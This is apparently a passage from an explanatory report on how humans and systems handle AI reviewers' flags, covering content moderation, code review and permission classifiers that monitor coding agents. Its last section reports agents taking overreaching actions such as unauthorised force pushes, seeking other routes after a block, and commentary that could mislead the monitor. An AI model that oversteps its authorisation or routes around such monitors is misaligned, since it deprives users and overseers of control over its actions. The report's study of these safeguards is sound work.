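Deciding first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think before continuing. Other forms include a required delay, a checklist, and hiding the AI's advice until the person asks for it.

In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photos of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

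| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. Much of the effect may therefore have come from people becoming more sceptical of the AI whether or not it was right.

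People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Results with a language model are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some containing deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these exercises significantly reduced acceptance of flawed work compared with asking no questions. The assumption questions worked better than the what-if questions, yet participants considered the what-if questions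 more helpful. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers also found that feedback was less accurate with the assumption questions than with no questions.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A platform should therefore test a forcing step on its own moderators before requiring it. A 30-second wait, for example, delays every flag review, and moderators can spend that time looking at another screen.

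### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Under *evaluative AI*, the system doesn't necessarily recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which possibility to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. A moderator could ask about the possibility that the nurse was selling drugs, and the system would show the offer to "drop one off" as evidence for it and the missing price as evidence against it. The moderator could then examine the possibility that the nurse was giving the kits away, which the word "FREE" on the poster would support.

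Le and colleagues tested this idea on house prices. Participants had to decide whether a house's price was low, medium or high from six features, such as its age and location. For each feature, the system calculated a *weight of evidence*:

weight = log(probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability of the feature if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In the earlier cheating case, honest students were 30 times as likely as cheaters to have a history of drafts, so Lena's drafts would have a negative weight, log(1/30), for the hypothesis that she cheated.

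People who saw the weights for all three prices made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation and the weights behind it. They followed fewer of the system's mistakes, but also ignored its correct predictions slightly more often. The system was a simple statistical classifier, and a language model that lists evidence for and against a flag has no comparable way to calculate the weights. A later experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged little with the evidence, which people must read for the procedure to work.

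Rewording a flag is a simpler way to make disagreement easier. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 954 people summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice recommended an action, as in "you should call for police help", non-experts' odds of calling the police were 1.55 times as high for Black men as for white men. When it only flagged a "risk of violence", the odds were about equal. Clinicians showed a similar pattern.

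But non-experts also largely ignored the descriptive flags from an unbiased model. A descriptive flag such as "Mentions a medicine and a private delivery" may leave a moderator freer to disagree than an instruction such as "Remove: drug sales", but it may also be easier to dismiss when it is correct.

### A second AI that argues against the flag

A flag that includes the AI reviewer's reasoning gives the moderator only the argument that the post breaks the rule. A platform can have a second AI argue that it doesn't. The two AIs respond to each other, and the moderator decides. AI safety researchers call this *debate* and study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable than they are.

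In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In 140 sessions, the single copy argued against someone who had started with the right answer, and only 49.3% of those people had the right answer at the end.

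*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about obscure scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but a single advocate brought no improvement. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

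In these experiments, each side was equally likely to be right. If 90% of flags are correct, the second AI will argue for the wrong side nine times out of ten, and a persuasive one could get many correct flags overturned. The second AI should therefore be free to report that it has no good argument. Debate is also slow, with sessions in the COVID-19 experiment lasting about 11 minutes, although a moderator could read one short argument from each side in much less time.

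Replacing the moderator with an AI judge would save that time, but Carro and colleagues found that debate helped weaker AI judges far less reliably than it helped people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude's drop may be due to chance.

An AI meant to check a flag independently, rather than argue against it, should not see the flag. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but noticed that its analysis still seemed to draw on them.

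### A second person who doesn't know the first result

A colleague's decision influences a moderator just as a flag does, so a second moderator should see neither the flag nor the first moderator's decision. If the two disagree, a third person decides.

The largest body of evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where two people read each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. Neither reader used AI. If the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time when the first opinion was hidden and 33.0% when it was visible. Hiding the first opinion made almost no difference when the first reader saw nothing wrong. Where readers worked blind, 22.1% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere, and cancer detection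 rates were similar.

Some of this may reflect differences between screening centres, because first readers, who never saw another opinion, also called back fewer women where the second reader worked blind. But Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in call-backs within the six centres that used both methods.

A second reader finds more problems and raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, second readers called back another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. A platform faces the same trade-off when it decides how to combine two verdicts on a flag. Suppose each moderator independently overturns 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones:

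| Rule for overturning | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two moderators is enough | 84% | 19% |
| Two moderators, with a third if they disagree | 65% | 3% |

The second rule corrects many more wrong flags than the third, which mainly keeps correct flags from being overturned. The gains would be smaller in practice, because moderators will often misjudge the same posts.

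Blind review at least doubles staff time, so it makes sense to use it on a random sample of ordinary flags. That won't correct mistakes outside the sample, but it shows how common they are. The software also needs to enforce the blinding. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the UK allow second readers to unblind themselves.

### Planting flags with known answers

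Airports measure screeners' attention without relying on a second opinion. Their software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into images of passengers' bags, and shows the screener immediately after each detection that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard go back for training. A platform could similarly add wrong flags to a moderator's queue and reveal the answer after each decision. It could use old posts whose status it already knows, so that no user is affected.

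In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find rare targets. Students searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which forced delays failed to solve the problem.

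The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding an O. A moderator who practises on misquoted slurs may therefore get no better at noticing that naloxone was free. Platforms can plant only mistakes that someone has already found, so the subtlest ones will be missing. Planted cases can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that visual artefacts and implausible scenes could make the airport system less effective.

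Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help by making targets seem more common. Planted wrong flags could likewise make wrong flags seem more common, and because posts are more ambiguous than letters, moderators might start overturning right flags too. A platform should therefore plant both kinds, so that it can estimate how often moderators overturn each and calculate d′. If moderators overturn 60% of wrong flags, an estimate based on 100 planted wrong flags will usually be within 10 percentage points of that rate.

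In the letter experiment, about a quarter of the trials were planted, which would take up a lot of reviewers' time on a platform. A much smaller share is enough for measurement over a few weeks, but may not improve reviewers' attention much.

### Clicks, scores and authority

None of these procedures will help much if disagreeing with a flag creates more work for the moderator. Beck and colleagues found that extra work discourages people from rejecting an AI's answer, so confirming and overturning a flag should take the same number of clicks and the same amount of written justification.

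One-click acceptance may let wrong suggestions through. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied experts who labelled text with help from an older model. When the model marked the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the median user accepted the label 17% of the time, but users varied widely, possibly because accepting took a single click. Users with suggestions labelled 58% of the important passages that the model had left unmarked, compared with 74% for users without suggestions.

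Performance scores can discourage disagreement if they measure how often moderators agree with the AI reviewer. If 80% of flags are right, a moderator who judges every flag correctly scores 80%, while one who confirms every flag scores 100%. Auditing only overturned flags has a similar effect, since a moderator who confirms a wrong flag never learns of the mistake.

Rewarding people for overturning flags would be just as misguided. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern about their image made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow AI advice that they knew was 85% accurate. Their own answers, which they used instead, were right only about 25% of the time. It is safer to score moderators on how they handle planted flags, some right and some wrong. Adding money may not help much, though. Beck and colleagues offered a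 £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and it made no meaningful difference to accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was too small or people were already doing their best.

Moderators need enough time to check each flag. A quota of 400 flags in six working hours leaves 54 seconds for each, so a moderator who opens the photo, reads the comments and checks the exceptions to the rule will fall behind. Moderators also need the authority to undo everything the flag caused, including the penalty on the nurse's account as well as the removal of the post. A required sign-off need not stop people from disagreeing, as the child-welfare hotline workers showed, but a platform that requires approval to overturn a serious flag should require the same approval to confirm one.

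### Saving the slow procedures for the flags that need them

The main objection to these procedures is that they slow review and people dislike them. In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex and tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they liked and trusted most. A platform that used every procedure on every flag would need far more moderators, and many of them would look for shortcuts.

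The answer is triage, which means reserving the slow procedures for flags that are uncertain, have serious consequences or are hard to undo. Suppose a platform has 10,000 flags a day, and each moderator spends 360 minutes a day on reviews. At a minute per flag, it needs 28 moderators. Suppose the full treatment, in which a moderator decides first and reads arguments from both sides before a second person reviews the post blind, takes eight minutes. Using it on everything would require 223 moderators. The platform could instead divide the work like this:

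| Flags | Number per day | Procedure | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and easy to reverse | 8,500 | Ordinary review | 1 | 8,500 |
| Uncertain | 1,200 | Decide first, then see the flag | 3 | 3,600 |
| Serious or hard to undo | 300 | Full treatment | 8 | 2,400 |
| Blind second review of 5% of the confident flags | 425 | Ordinary review without the flag | 1 | 425 |
| Planted flags | 300 | Ordinary review | 1 | 300 |

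This takes 15,225 minutes, or 43 moderators. To judge whether the extra time is well spent, the platform can calculate how much of it goes into each additional mistake corrected:

extra minutes per additional wrong flag overturned = extra minutes per flag / (share of flags that are wrong × rise in the correct-overturn rate)

Suppose 40% of the uncertain flags are wrong, and deciding first raises the correct-overturn rate from 50% to 70%. Correcting each additional mistake then takes 2 / (0.4 × 0.2), or 25 minutes. If 20% of the serious flags are wrong and the full treatment raises the rate from 50% to 80%, each additional correction takes about 117 minutes, which may be reasonable when someone could lose an account. Perhaps 10% of the confident flags are wrong, so the same treatment would take 233 minutes per additional correction, often just to restore a comment. These estimates don't account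 for correct flags that moderators overturn because of the slower procedures, which the platform would have to measure with planted flags.

Even with this division of work, 850 of the 1,390 wrong flags are high-confidence, and ordinary review fails to correct half of those. The platform uses blind second reviews to find out which types of flag these uncorrected errors come from. If most involve medicines, the platform can move every flag under the medicines rule to the slower procedure, regardless of the AI reviewer's confidence.

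## Flags on code

A programmer who doubts a flag can often check it by running the program, so wrong flags on code should be easier to overturn than wrong flags on posts. But developers rarely answer an AI reviewer's comments, and running the program may not show whether anything is wrong with it.

### How developers answer a comment

Developers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits that others can review before it joins the shared project. The AI reviewer comments on particular lines. Anthropic says its Code Review tool uses several agents to examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. It then checks the suspected problems against how the code behaves, to filter out wrong flags before a developer sees them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the tool finds something to report in 84% of the company's own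 changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

On GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, the AI reviewer Copilot normally leaves comments that don't block the change. Developers can react to a comment, reply to it, hide it or mark it as resolved, but GitHub warns that Copilot doesn't see the replies. Anthropic's tool doesn't respond to replies either, according to a guide from the software company Augment Code. Replies therefore reach only colleagues, though developers can still close a comment on their own.

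GitHub (2026) added three reasons for resolving a Copilot comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". A project can also require developers to resolve every comment before merging a change, which gives a hurried developer a motive to close comments without judging them.

Code scanners, which search for potential security flaws, raise alerts, and a developer either fixes the code or formally dismisses the alert with a reason. A team using either kind of tool can also suppress a rule, which stops the tool from raising that kind of flag.

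### Most disagreement leaves no record

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* tracked 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer can resolve a comment after deciding that it is wrong, so these figures don't measure precision. They also leave out some comments that developers accepted. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had agreed with the comment or fixed the problem without marking the comment as resolved.

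The differences between the tools are also hard to interpret. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned code that didn't work properly, while Copilot also commented a good deal on documentation and style. Developers acted on comments about faults somewhat less often than on comments about maintainability, so Codex's lower rate may partly reflect the kind of problem it comments on.

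Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 1,056 (7%) received a reply. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the developer thought the comment was wrong, thought it was trivial or never read it. When developers replied but hadn't accepted the comment, the most common reason was that the code was deliberately written that way (112 of the 470 discussions), followed by an incorrect suggestion (67). In one case, an agent flagged an alert for staying on the screen too long, and the developer explained that it should disappear only when the next page loaded. In another 12 discussions, the agent had missed an existing fix, which in one case was four lines above the flagged line.

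Core developers cited a deliberate design in 29% of the sampled discussions they took part in, compared with 17% for other contributors. The other contributors may have received fewer comments about deliberate choices, but they may also have been less able to recognise those choices. A newcomer who doesn't know why the alert stays on the screen might treat that as a bug and change it.

The best predictor of whether developers accepted a comment was whether it included an edit they could apply directly. They accepted 75.5% of comments with an edit and 64.6% of those without one. After adjusting for other features, the odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for comments with an edit. Developers accepted longer comments slightly less often, and the median length was 356 characters for accepted comments and 405 for the rest. These features don't predict much about an individual comment. A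 model using all the measured features scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

A suggested edit may help because it shows exactly what problem the AI reviewer is flagging. It also makes accepting the comment easier than arguing with it, which could lead developers to accept more incorrect comments as well as more correct ones. The study can't separate these effects because the researchers didn't establish which comments were correct.

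The study's dates also conflict. It includes only projects with at least one pull request created after December 2024, but its stated cutoff for the pull requests analyzed is December 2023. The earlier date is probably a mistake, since the newest of the agents, according to the paper, appeared only in December 2024. The conflict leaves the age of the comments uncertain, so the resolution rates may not describe the current versions of these tools.

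### What a reproduction proves

An AI reviewer can support a code flag with a *reproduction*, which is either an input and the output it produces or a command and its result. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well recent models use this kind of evidence. The study used 90 AI-written fixes for reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based on the project's official fixes. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every fix at three levels of effort and could run the code.

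The models rejected a fix in 232 of the 810 reviews, and 216 of those rejections included a reproduction. The rejected fix was correct in 27 cases. Only 16 rejections lacked a reproduction, so at least 11 of these 27 false alarms included one.

In 24 of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer described a real defect. The official fix shares the defect in 18 of those cases. Five of the other defects were outside what the original report asked for, and one was covered by it. Of the remaining three false alarms, one described a defect that doesn't occur and two could not be verified. Language models did this classification and nobody checked it by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

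A reproduction therefore shows that the program behaves as the AI reviewer claims, but not whether that behaviour is a defect or whether this change should fix it. Suppose a programmer adds a function that calculates the average waiting time at a clinic, and the AI reviewer shows that it crashes on an empty list. Running the function again will confirm the crash, but the programmer can still argue that the list is never empty, that a crash is better than a misleading average of zero, or that empty lists should be handled in another pull request. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as the code that calls the function, its documentation or the task description.

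The flag should make those arguments possible by giving the source of the expectation as well as the reproduction:

> **Crash on an empty list**
> Reproduction: `average_wait([])` stops with a division-by-zero error
> Expected: a result for any list, according to the function's description
> How it could happen: `daily_report` passes an empty list on days with no visits

The programmer might reply that `daily_report` skips days with no visits before it calls the function. That would refute the last line and probably invalidate the flag, even though the reproduction is accurate. When an AI reviewer flags a change to existing code, it should also run the same input on the old version. If the old version fails the same way, the change didn't introduce the problem.

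The researchers' answer key had the same problem. After checking all 90 labels, Shen and colleagues changed eight fixes from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. They changed seven of the eight because the stricter test demanded a detail that the original report didn't specify, such as the name of an internal function, and the other because the test was broken. A later check by a language model found that for 32 of the 55 fixes still labelled wrong, the original report may not require what the failing test checks. Somebody still has to decide whether a test is fair, because running it doesn't show that.

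The models' precision would also be lower in everyday use than these counts suggest, because 55 of the 90 fixes were wrong. In the larger set of Django fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, only about one in six failed the stricter ones. At that rate, about 65% of Opus's rejections and about 27% of Haiku's would be right at medium effort. These estimates are rough because they rest on two false alarms by Opus and seven by Haiku among 35 correct fixes. But they suggest that developers using a cheaper model could see many wrong flags with accurate reproductions.

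Asking the same model to review the code again may not help. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and reached the same verdict every time. A developer who wants a real second opinion should supply new information, such as the reason the list can't be empty.

The absence of a flag isn't good evidence that code is correct, either. At every setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong fix, the model described the defect in its feedback. The models often found the relevant behaviour and judged that it didn't matter, so developers should see those observations as well as the verdict.

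### Knowledge that isn't in the code

What counts as a defect often depends on things a team knows but has never written down. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Different groups answered different questions. The table shows the share who met each problem with AI review at least half the time:

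| Problem | Developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| The comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| The comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | 32% |
| The feedback was difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

These figures are developers' impressions of how often they had problems, so the 35% doesn't mean 35% of comments were inaccurate. The response rate was also low, at 9% including partly completed surveys. Still, developers complained about length more often than accuracy, which is a reason to keep the visible part of a code flag as short as the example above.

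Among developers asked how they respond to AI comments on changes they review, 89% had checked whether a comment was valid and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. But checking can fail when a comment is plausible. One developer told Newman and colleagues about comments that made no sense but looked reasonable, so people changed the code and introduced new problems. These are commission errors, like a moderator confirming a wrong flag, but they add a new fault to a working program.

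The obvious remedy is to write the missing knowledge down where the AI reviewer can read it. More than half of the developers asked had used instructions specific to their team or project, or seen others use them. Such instructions can prevent wrong flags like the one about the alert, but they can also cause new ones. A developer in the study complained that AI agents sometimes treat a documented decision more strictly than the team intended. Instructions should therefore include the reason for a rule and its known exceptions. For the clinic's software, "functions may assume non-empty lists because `daily_report` filters them" is more useful than "do not check for empty lists", because a reader can also see from it when the rule stops applying.

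Too many unimportant comments can bury the useful ones. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens by examining 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that developers closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords about serious matters such as crashes, security, performance or maintainability. In 60.2% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were signal, and 12 of the 13 tools averaged below 60% signal.

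The keywords classify comments by topic, not by accuracy, so a false warning of a crash counts as signal and a correct note about misleading documentation may count as noise. The study also didn't measure signal in merged pull requests, so we can't conclude from it that noisy comments cause people to abandon their work. Its figures better indicate how much AI reviewers write about minor matters than how many of their flags are wrong.

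### Google's "not useful" button

Google faced a similar problem with *static analysis*, which checks code for faults without running it. Its developers had largely given up on several such tools, partly because of false alarms. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the platform that replaced them, which shows its results as comments during code review.

Its central idea is the *effective false positive*, which is any report that a developer chooses not to act on. A report can be wrong without being an effective false positive. Google later gave the example of a check that flags a confusingly named command for searching a table. A developer may have used the command correctly but switch to a clearer one anyway. A report of a real fault can still be an effective false positive, if the developer doesn't understand it and leaves the code alone.

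Every comment in Tricorder has a "Not useful" link. People reviewing the code can also click "Please fix", and its author can apply a suggested edit. For each check, Google calculates:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

A check with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its author has to show progress in improving it. If the rate is above 25%, Google may switch the check off at once, although the Tricorder team usually works with the author first. The rate across all checks was typically about 5% in late 2014.

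When a developer clicks "Not useful", the tool also offers a prefilled bug report. For one check, 75% of these reports came from people misreading the message, and the check's author responded by rewording the message or linking to more documentation. So some flags that look wrong to developers are correct but unclearly worded.

The formula doesn't fully match the definition, because it leaves out reports that developers saw and ignored. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the rate mainly as a measure of annoyance. Among newer tools, developers left 27% of Copilot's comments unresolved, 33% of Cursor's and 45% of Codex's. All three figures exceed Google's 25% threshold, but they aren't comparable with Google's rate because they include comments that people ignored or quietly accepted.

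The new reasons for resolving Copilot comments would allow a fairer comparison. Suppose developers mark 70 comments as "Addressed", 20 as "Won't fix" and 10 as "Incorrect". They declined to act on 30% of the comments but considered only 10% wrong. The 30% helps a company decide whether this kind of comment deserves developers' attention, and the 10% is a rough guide to how often it is wrong. A company that used only the 30% figure could withdraw a check for real security flaws because developers find them tedious to fix, leaving the software's users to bear the risk.

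Google could switch off one check because each had a name and its own click record. An AI reviewer based on a language model may have no fixed list of checks. The operator would first need to label the reviewer's comments by type, such as "missing input check" or "possible crash", and calculate a rate for each. Otherwise, a good overall rate could hide one type of comment that is nearly always wrong.

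### Choosing a reason for dismissal

GitHub's code scanner lets developers record more precisely why they are closing an alert. Its reasons have long included "False positive", "Used in tests" and "Won't fix". GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) introduced a fourth, for flaws that remain in the code but that something outside it makes less dangerous. Only "False positive" clearly claims that the flag was wrong:

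| Reason | The developer's claim | Was the flag wrong? | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | The code is safe | Yes, if the claim is true | The code changes, or whatever makes it safe does |
| Used in tests | The flaw is only in code for testing | Only if the rule exempts test code | The project starts using the code elsewhere |
| Won't fix | Fixing the flaw would cost more than it is worth | Usually not | The flaw becomes more dangerous or easier to fix |
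| Mitigated | A firewall or similar control reduces the risk | No | Somebody changes or removes the control |

Copilot's reasons are less precise. A developer who wants the clinic's function to crash on an empty list could reasonably choose either "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". In the study of GitHub discussions, the most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the design was deliberate, so a separate reason such as "Intended" would make the records more informative. "Addressed" also relies on the developer's own report, whereas the code scanner checks the new code before closing a fixed alert.

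A mistaken dismissal can hide a real flaw from the whole team. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* explains that dismissing an alert closes it in every branch, and that later scans won't raise it again for the same code. Developers can reopen it only if they know it exists. They can also dismiss many alerts at once for the same reason. This saves time when the alerts share a mistake, but if some are correct, it dismisses those too. An explanatory comment is normally optional, and without one, a later reader may not know, for example, which firewall made the flaw safe.

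GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025) describes a stricter procedure that organisations can choose. A developer has to request a dismissal and explain it in writing, and the alert stays open unless an owner or security manager agrees. This is sensible for a leaked password. For minor alerts, it could make changing correct code easier than getting the alert dismissed, although in many projects a colleague would have to approve the change too.

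Suppressing a rule goes further than dismissing alerts, because it also rejects flags that nobody has seen yet. Google stopped letting individual developers hide results after finding that people gave up on a tool when they saw teammates adding the problems it flagged. Teams could still choose settings for a whole project. The change also exposed faults in the checks. Objective-C programmers had been hiding all the results of a style checker. When they began reporting them instead, Google discovered that the tool was applying the rules of another language, C++.

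Teams can suppress comments from Anthropic's reviewer through instruction files stored with the project. The narrowest instruction that works is usually best. Suppose a rule produces 100 flags, 80 of them wrong, and a folder of automatically generated code contains 70 of the wrong flags but only two of the correct ones. Suppressing the rule in just that folder removes most of the wrong flags and keeps 18 of the 20 correct ones. Suppressing it everywhere would remove only ten more wrong flags and lose those 18 correct ones.

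## Flags on the actions of AI agents

An AI reviewer flags an agent's command before it runs, so the user can't test the flag by trying the command. The user may not understand the command either, and the agent may have to wait while they work it out. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer whose agent worked alone from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If a wrong flag at 11 p.m. had made the agent wait for an answer, the agent would have lost six of those hours. Lifting a correct flag can do more harm, because some commands do permanent damage.

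### Two stages of checking

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaces most requests for permission with an AI reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in this mode. The agent can read files and edit most project files without review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including commands and web requests.

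The first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. It receives the same information but reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
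| Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. Judging by the real actions, the second stage overturns about 95% of the first stage's wrong flags and 11% of its right ones. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured these rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the AI reviewer now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the rates may have changed.

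In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a *force push*, which overwrites the shared history of a project.

Most blocks could still be wrong if overreach is rare. If one in 500 checked actions overreached, only about 29% of blocks would be right. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block. Gusto takes this as evidence that the AI reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocks were right.

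### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps looking for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, ordinary permission prompts return, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. Any permitted action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so an agent on a long task can be wrongly flagged many times without stopping to ask the user. In an automated job with no user to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and continues.

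Users can still find out about most blocks, because Claude Code displays a notice and adds the action to a "Recently denied" list. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the notice names the tool and gives a reason, but in most sessions the reason is always "Blocked by classifier". In those sessions, the AI reviewer only scores how severe an action is. Other sessions use a model that writes a short explanation, but users can't choose which model they get.

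This label is even less informative than the nurse's "Removed: drug sales", which at least named the type of violation. Users know whether they wanted the command, but not whether the AI reviewer objected to the deletion, the destination or the lack of consent.

The "Recently denied" list also describes shell commands in the agent's words, and users have to look in the conversation for the exact command. An agent that mistook shared branches for local ones might describe its command as "delete old local branches", and the user would see nothing wrong. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from the AI reviewer because it could mislead the reviewer. For the same reason, the list should show users the command itself.

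To contest a block, the user can select it in the list and press R, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again. Users can also say in their next message that they want the action. If the same kind of block recurs, they can add a standing exception or describe the system involved. Occasionally the AI reviewer produces no verdict, and Claude Code stops the action without adding it to the list.

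OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for the company's programming agent, Codex. Codex works in a *sandbox*, an area with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews its requests to go beyond it. This reviewer typically receives the output of earlier commands and Codex's visible messages, both of which Anthropic strips out. It can therefore check facts that auto mode's AI reviewer can't, but it is more exposed to misleading text. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the AI reviewer worse at catching overreach.

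Codex's reviewer gives the agent a written rationale, which offers more grounds for disagreement than a fixed label. The user can approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer denied. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it checks the retry, but can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

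*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer denied seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correctly denied, because users approve dangerous commands too. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, but these were synthetic cases, so the result isn't comparable with Anthropic's result on real ones.

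### Who should be able to lift a block

Auto mode has three types of block:

| Type of block | How it works | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denial | A fixed rule stops the action before the AI reviewer considers it | Only a change to the rule |
| Hard denial | The AI reviewer always blocks the action, such as sending company secrets outside | Nothing within auto mode |
| Soft denial | The AI reviewer blocks the action by default, such as a force push | A specific instruction from the user, or a standing exception |

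An instruction counts as specific if it directly describes the action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A standing exception permits a routine action that a soft denial would otherwise block. Users can also write an *ask rule*, which makes Claude Code request permission whenever the agent tries a certain kind of action.

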